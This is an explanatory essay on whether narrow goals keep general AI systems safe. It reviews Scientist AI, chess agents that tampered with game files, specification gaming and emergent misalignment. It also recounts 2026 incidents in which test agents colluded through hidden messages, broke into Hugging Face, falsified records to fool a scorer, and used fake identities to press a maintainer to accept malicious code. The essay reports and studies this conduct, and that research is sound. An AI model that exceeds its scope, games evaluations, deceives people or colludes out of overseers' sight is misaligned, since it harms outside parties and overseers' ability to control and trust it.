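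In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues go further and propose Scientist AI, a system that doesn't act at all. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system would have no goals for the world, so it would have no plans that anyone could block. People could use it to speed up research or as a check on AI agents that others had built.

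On the strawberry project, the growers could ask how likely young printed cells are to survive for a week and get an honest estimate, such as 30%, instead of whatever answer would please them. They would then have to decide what to try, run the experiments and enter the results themselves. This would slow the project less than expected, because plants grow slowly and the growers would spend much of their time waiting anyway. It would slow a project that needed thousands of quick decisions far more.

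The growers would be tempted to automate those decisions. A short program could prompt the system for a thousand plans, collect its estimates of how likely each was to work, and send the best one to the laboratory's machines. Together, the program and the system would choose actions by their expected results, which would make them an agent even though neither is one alone. Whether Scientist AI stays non-agentic therefore depends on its users as well as its design.

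A system used as a check on an agent would estimate the chance that each proposed action causes serious harm and block any action above some limit. Suppose a project takes 10,000 actions, their risks are independent, and each is just under a limit of one in 10,000. The chance of at least one serious harm is then about 63%. Lowering the limit to one in a million reduces it to about 1%, but the system would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately, and it would block many more safe actions. It is especially hard to show that a new procedure on living tissue meets that limit, because nobody has tried it before.

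### Planning over short spans

Taylor worries less about systems that don't look far ahead, and language models are her main example. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next word correctly, so it tends to discourage the model from making a worse prediction now to make later words easier to predict. This removes most of the old worry that AI systems that only answer questions might manipulate the world to make it more predictable. Taylor adds, more speculatively, that a simple model trained on short-term results might still end up planning far ahead.

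She was describing systems trained mainly by prediction, with some trial and error in short, easily simulated tasks. Developers have since put more effort into training agents on jobs with many steps, because customers want long jobs done. Her argument still applies to systems with short horizons, but it covers fewer of the systems people use now.

Giving an AI short tasks also doesn't guarantee that it has only short-term goals. An AI with long-term goals might do well on every short task in order to stay in use, so Taylor doesn't regard obedience over short periods as strong evidence of what a system values. She compares two cases: such an AI could stop complying once it had enough power to get what it wanted, or it could behave well in training and change once deployed. Giving it a new task every hour would do nothing to prevent either.

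A short time horizon also doesn't prevent lasting effects. An AI that planned only for that afternoon could still build the machines that go on replicating after the last car is pink. An AI that ignores everything after its deadline has no reason to avoid lasting damage, though it has no reason to cause it either. A short horizon does reduce the danger that an AI will gradually accumulate money, influence or copies of itself for later use.

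The drawback is that somebody has to divide a long project into short ones. Taylor thinks this would leave people with at least some of the work they would have done without AI, and would put cautious companies at a disadvantage against those with long-horizon systems. If an AI tending strawberries optimizes only for the state of the fruit tomorrow, the growers have to tell it what a good fruit looks like on each day of its growth. They won't know until they have grown many strawberries and worked out which early signs predict a matching pair. They could train a second AI to set the daily targets, but that AI would have to predict the fruit's condition weeks ahead, and if it chose the targets that led to the best final result, it would be planning over the fruit's entire growth.

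## How general AI systems have behaved when given narrow tasks

If the risk claim is right, some general systems with small goals should still take actions that the people who set the task did not authorise. By 2026 researchers had seen this in experiments, and AI agents working on bounded tests had attacked real organisations. It is harder to tell how much the size of the goal contributed, because ability, training, instructions and access to the outside world also affect what an agent does.

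### Agents told to win at chess

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told agents built on language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. The agents had practically no chance of winning by playing well. But they could run commands on the computer that hosted the game and change its files, and some tampered with the record of the game instead of losing.

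*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which compares its own experiment with Palisade's, lists OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the models that tried to cheat without encouragement. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which developers train partly by trial and error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would fail. In Palisade's February 2025 figures, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and won by cheating in 6%, while R1 tried in 11%.

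Stockfish had the same narrow objective as these agents and plays far better chess, but unlike them it is a narrow system and couldn't have cheated. It takes in a position and returns a legal move, so it can't edit a file, however badly it is losing. Making it stronger would only improve its moves.

The agent and Stockfish also had different access. An agent that could only submit moves couldn't have changed the files either, and Stockfish couldn't have used a command line even if it had one. Cheating required both ability and opportunity, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

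A person given the same instruction would understand that rearranging the pieces doesn't count as winning, though some people would say the agents did nothing wrong because nobody had forbidden them to touch the files. A more serious limitation of the study is that the agents couldn't win by playing honestly. It shows what some agents do when they have to cheat or lose, but provides little evidence of how often they would cheat in a game they could win.

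*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and found specification gaming in reasoning models from all the leading AI companies. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task in a way its makers didn't want. Trial-and-error training increased it substantially, and so did letting a model reason for longer. Standard precautions applied when the models were used reduced it but didn't eliminate it. However, in most of the test environments at least one model rarely cheated, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way. The researchers couldn't inspect how the companies had trained their models, so they couldn't tell whether the cheating came from particular exploits that training had rewarded or from a general style of reasoning.

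### Narrow training is not a narrow goal

"Emergent misalignment," which people often bring up in the same discussions, is evidence about how narrow training affects a model's behavior on other subjects, rather than how general systems behave when given narrow tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. On a selected set of open-ended questions about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

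In one control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. That model didn't become hostile, so the insecure code alone can't have caused the hostility. The hostile model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip insecure code to someone who trusted it.

Betley and colleagues trained a model on a narrow task, and its bad conduct spread from programming to conversation about the future of humanity. This is a reason to doubt that developers can confine bad conduct to one subject. Yudkowsky thinks that ability spreads in a similar way, so that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The experiment did not test whether a model given a narrow goal would go beyond it.

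The misalignment spread unevenly, though. Even on the selected questions, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried to find a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well and did less damage elsewhere, but didn't find a good one.

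This could matter to anyone who adapts a general system to a narrow job. If growers trained an AI to report on strawberry cells and accidentally rewarded it for inventing plausible counts, they might also change how it behaved in matters unrelated to strawberries.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. Each task was narrow. The agent had to retrieve one piece of data, called a flag, from one target using one particular flaw, and under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure.

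OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, gaining control of parts of its production systems and access to private data.

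Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own agents until a week later. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

### What the agents were after

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given a similar account in July, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

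Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to make an illegitimate success appear legitimate, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's private data how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

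The accounts may differ partly because they cover different times, since agents were asking each other for published material about the tests before the attack began. Both imply that the agents broke into a company to get a passing score on a small task.

The incident is a real example of the earlier worry that giving an AI a limited goal may not limit how hard it works on it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI building fortresses around its strawberries to make success more certain. These agents already had what they needed for a perfect score, but kept working for days because they didn't believe it would count.

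Some of the agents deliberately ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One group recruited agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer. An AI that cared only about its own flag would have had little reason to agree. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their peers, and OpenAI suspects that this came from training that rewarded cooperation with other agents. That fits Turner's picture of an AI's motives as habits built up by training better than the picture of a single-minded maximiser, although the habits were no safer.

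The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in anyway. At least one refused because it judged the project malicious. The agents understood the limits of their task well enough to discuss breaking them. Much of the worry about small goals concerns a different problem, that an AI will misunderstand what its makers mean, as with the program that mistakes bright pixels for tanks.

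Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% succeeded at least once, though only in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to use the message board.

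Training had made OpenAI's agents more likely to break rules. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the training runs for the research model.

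The research model had learned from experience that looking for workarounds worked, so the incident is weaker evidence that any capable system with a small goal would have done the same. This doesn't weaken the risk claim much, though. Developers train for persistence because hard tasks require it, and OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every exercise can be solved properly. A developer who wanted an AI for the strawberry task would face both problems, since the AI would need to persist for years at something that might be impossible.

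OpenAI had also run the test without the filters and instructions that it uses in its products. It later found that adding the product's usual instructions and software could reduce how often a model compromised systems during ExploitGym tasks by more than a hundredfold. The task was equally narrow in both conditions, so its narrowness doesn't explain the difference. If OpenAI's result holds up, telling a system how to behave can prevent far more of this behavior than giving it a narrow task.

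The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards. A hundredfold reduction would also have left about seven of the 700 attackers. In July, individual agents made several of the important discoveries and then shared them with the others. Seven agents might have found less to share, but nobody has tested whether they could still have done serious damage.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so most were not among the 1,200. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because agents that never found the message board never had to decide whether to join the attack.

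The investigation by Wijk and colleagues has other limits. They had six days on site and over a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants independent researchers to investigate what causes the most serious ones.

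### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also had an incident later that month. It had set agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and some of them took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and counts 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs.

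| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then created several fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

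Although its task was technical and the network was imaginary, the agent tried to deceive real people when a technical solution looked impossible. Ngo had suggested that an AI trained on science might become very good at science without becoming good at much else. Mythos 5, like other language models, was instead trained on text about every subject, so even on a narrow task it could use what it knew about persuasion as easily as what it knew about networks. Its deception failed, so the incident is better evidence that it was willing to manipulate people than that it was good at it.

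AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. In others, an agent acted out of scope even when it had all the instructions it needed. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the instructions listed which networks were in scope and named some systems that weren't, but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI isn't sure when the agents realised they were dealing with real people.

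The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not entirely separate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. So the 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this if it started fresh each time.

Of the 122 runs, 112 contained no unsanctioned action. At that rate, a company that gave agents 1,000 tasks under similar conditions would still expect about 80 runs with unsanctioned actions. It would probably have its filters on and its instructions set up properly, which should lower the number, but AISI's data doesn't show by how much.

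### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI moved this kind of test into a full simulation, with fictional open-source projects and maintainers, and used it to examine GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. AISI reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's safety overview adds that Astra was much less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or do similar things when it was browsing or doing office work. OpenAI also said that in one test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks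 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by the software-security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for quoting these figures but leaving out the independent results.

Both sets of results could be accurate. Developers can train a model not to repeat known failures, but it may still misbehave when it meets an opportunity that its training didn't cover. Carlsmith describes this problem as an AI finding a strategy that its aversions don't cover.

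Greater skill can also produce an increase like this if testers count only completed attacks. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but the older one completes only a fifth of its attempts and the newer one nearly all of them. The newer model would look about five times as bad, although it was no more inclined to break the rules, only better at it. The people attacked wouldn't care about the difference, but it matters for deciding whether to work on a model's motives or on what it can access.

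### Whether a biology task would have the same effect

Most of these incidents happened during cyber tests, so they may be a misleading guide to behaviour on other narrow tasks. An agent in such a test is supposed to break into something, whereas an AI looking after strawberry plants doesn't start out with permission to attack anything. Out-of-scope attacks in these tests also use the same methods as the authorised ones, and the testers have often switched off the filters that would block them.

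But OpenAI found earlier cases in ordinary tasks. In May 2026 it asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files online. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access. After reasoning about it for a long time, the agent tried to get around the restriction. A few days later another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day a third agent, looking for the same file, used a login token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public.

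Nobody had asked these agents to break into anything, and one of the tasks involved biology. Like the ExploitGym agents, they were missing a resource and had plenty of time to look for it. OpenAI chose these cases because they helped explain the later attack, so they don't show how often such things happen in ordinary work. But they do make it less likely that the subject of the test alone explains the attack.

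An AI on the strawberry project would sometimes be in the same position. It might need another laboratory's private measurements of how plant cells respond to auxin. Access to that laboratory's computers could provide the measurements, but it wouldn't make fruit grow faster. The physical parts of the work would therefore offer fewer shortcuts than a cyber test does, although falsifying a cell count would still be easy.

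This behaviour seems to appear when a task is very difficult, it is unclear whether the task is possible, and the system has a large budget for trying. These conditions also make people think a task needs a general system. The evidence from agents is therefore probably more relevant to the strawberry task than to small jobs such as booking a table, which an agent can usually finish in the expected way.

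### A comparison that would isolate the goal

The risk claim is a comparison between a general system with a narrow goal and the same system with a broad one, but all the agents described here had narrow goals. Their behavior shows that a narrow goal isn't enough to keep a system within its limits, but not whether the same agents would have behaved worse with a broad goal.

Researchers could test this by changing the size of a model's goal while keeping its tools and instructions the same. One group of agents would have to retrieve a single flag and stop, and another would have to retrieve as many as it could in the same time. If both groups went out of scope equally often, that would support the risk claim. If the agents with one flag did so much less often, narrowing the goal would help more than Yudkowsky thinks.

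The targets have to be equally difficult for both groups. An agent with many targets can leave a hard one and try another, but an agent with only one target cannot. It might therefore behave worse because it is stuck, which would make the small goal look more dangerous than it is. The researchers could avoid this by making every target solvable in one version of the experiment and every target impossible in another.

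They would also need to vary access and capability separately. Half the agents could work in a sealed network and half in one connected to a simulated internet. They could also compare a smaller and a larger model given the same training, since Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in too many ways for a comparison to be very informative. Two goals, two levels of access and two models make eight groups for each level of difficulty.

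Suppose out-of-scope actions occur in 20% of runs with the large goal and 10% with the small one. The researchers would need about 200 runs in each group, or 3,200 across both levels of difficulty, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates were 6% and 3%, they would need about 750 in each group, or 12,000 in total. The runs would have to be independent, so no agent could leave messages or accounts for the next. The researchers should also count attempts separately from successes, to avoid mistaking a more skilful model for a less obedient one.

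Researchers could then repeat the experiment in a simulated biology laboratory with private datasets, slow suppliers and an inspector who sometimes refuses approval. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its ExploitGym tests in July, so a company of that size could manage the runs. Writing a large goal and a small one that are equally hard would probably take more work than running the experiment.
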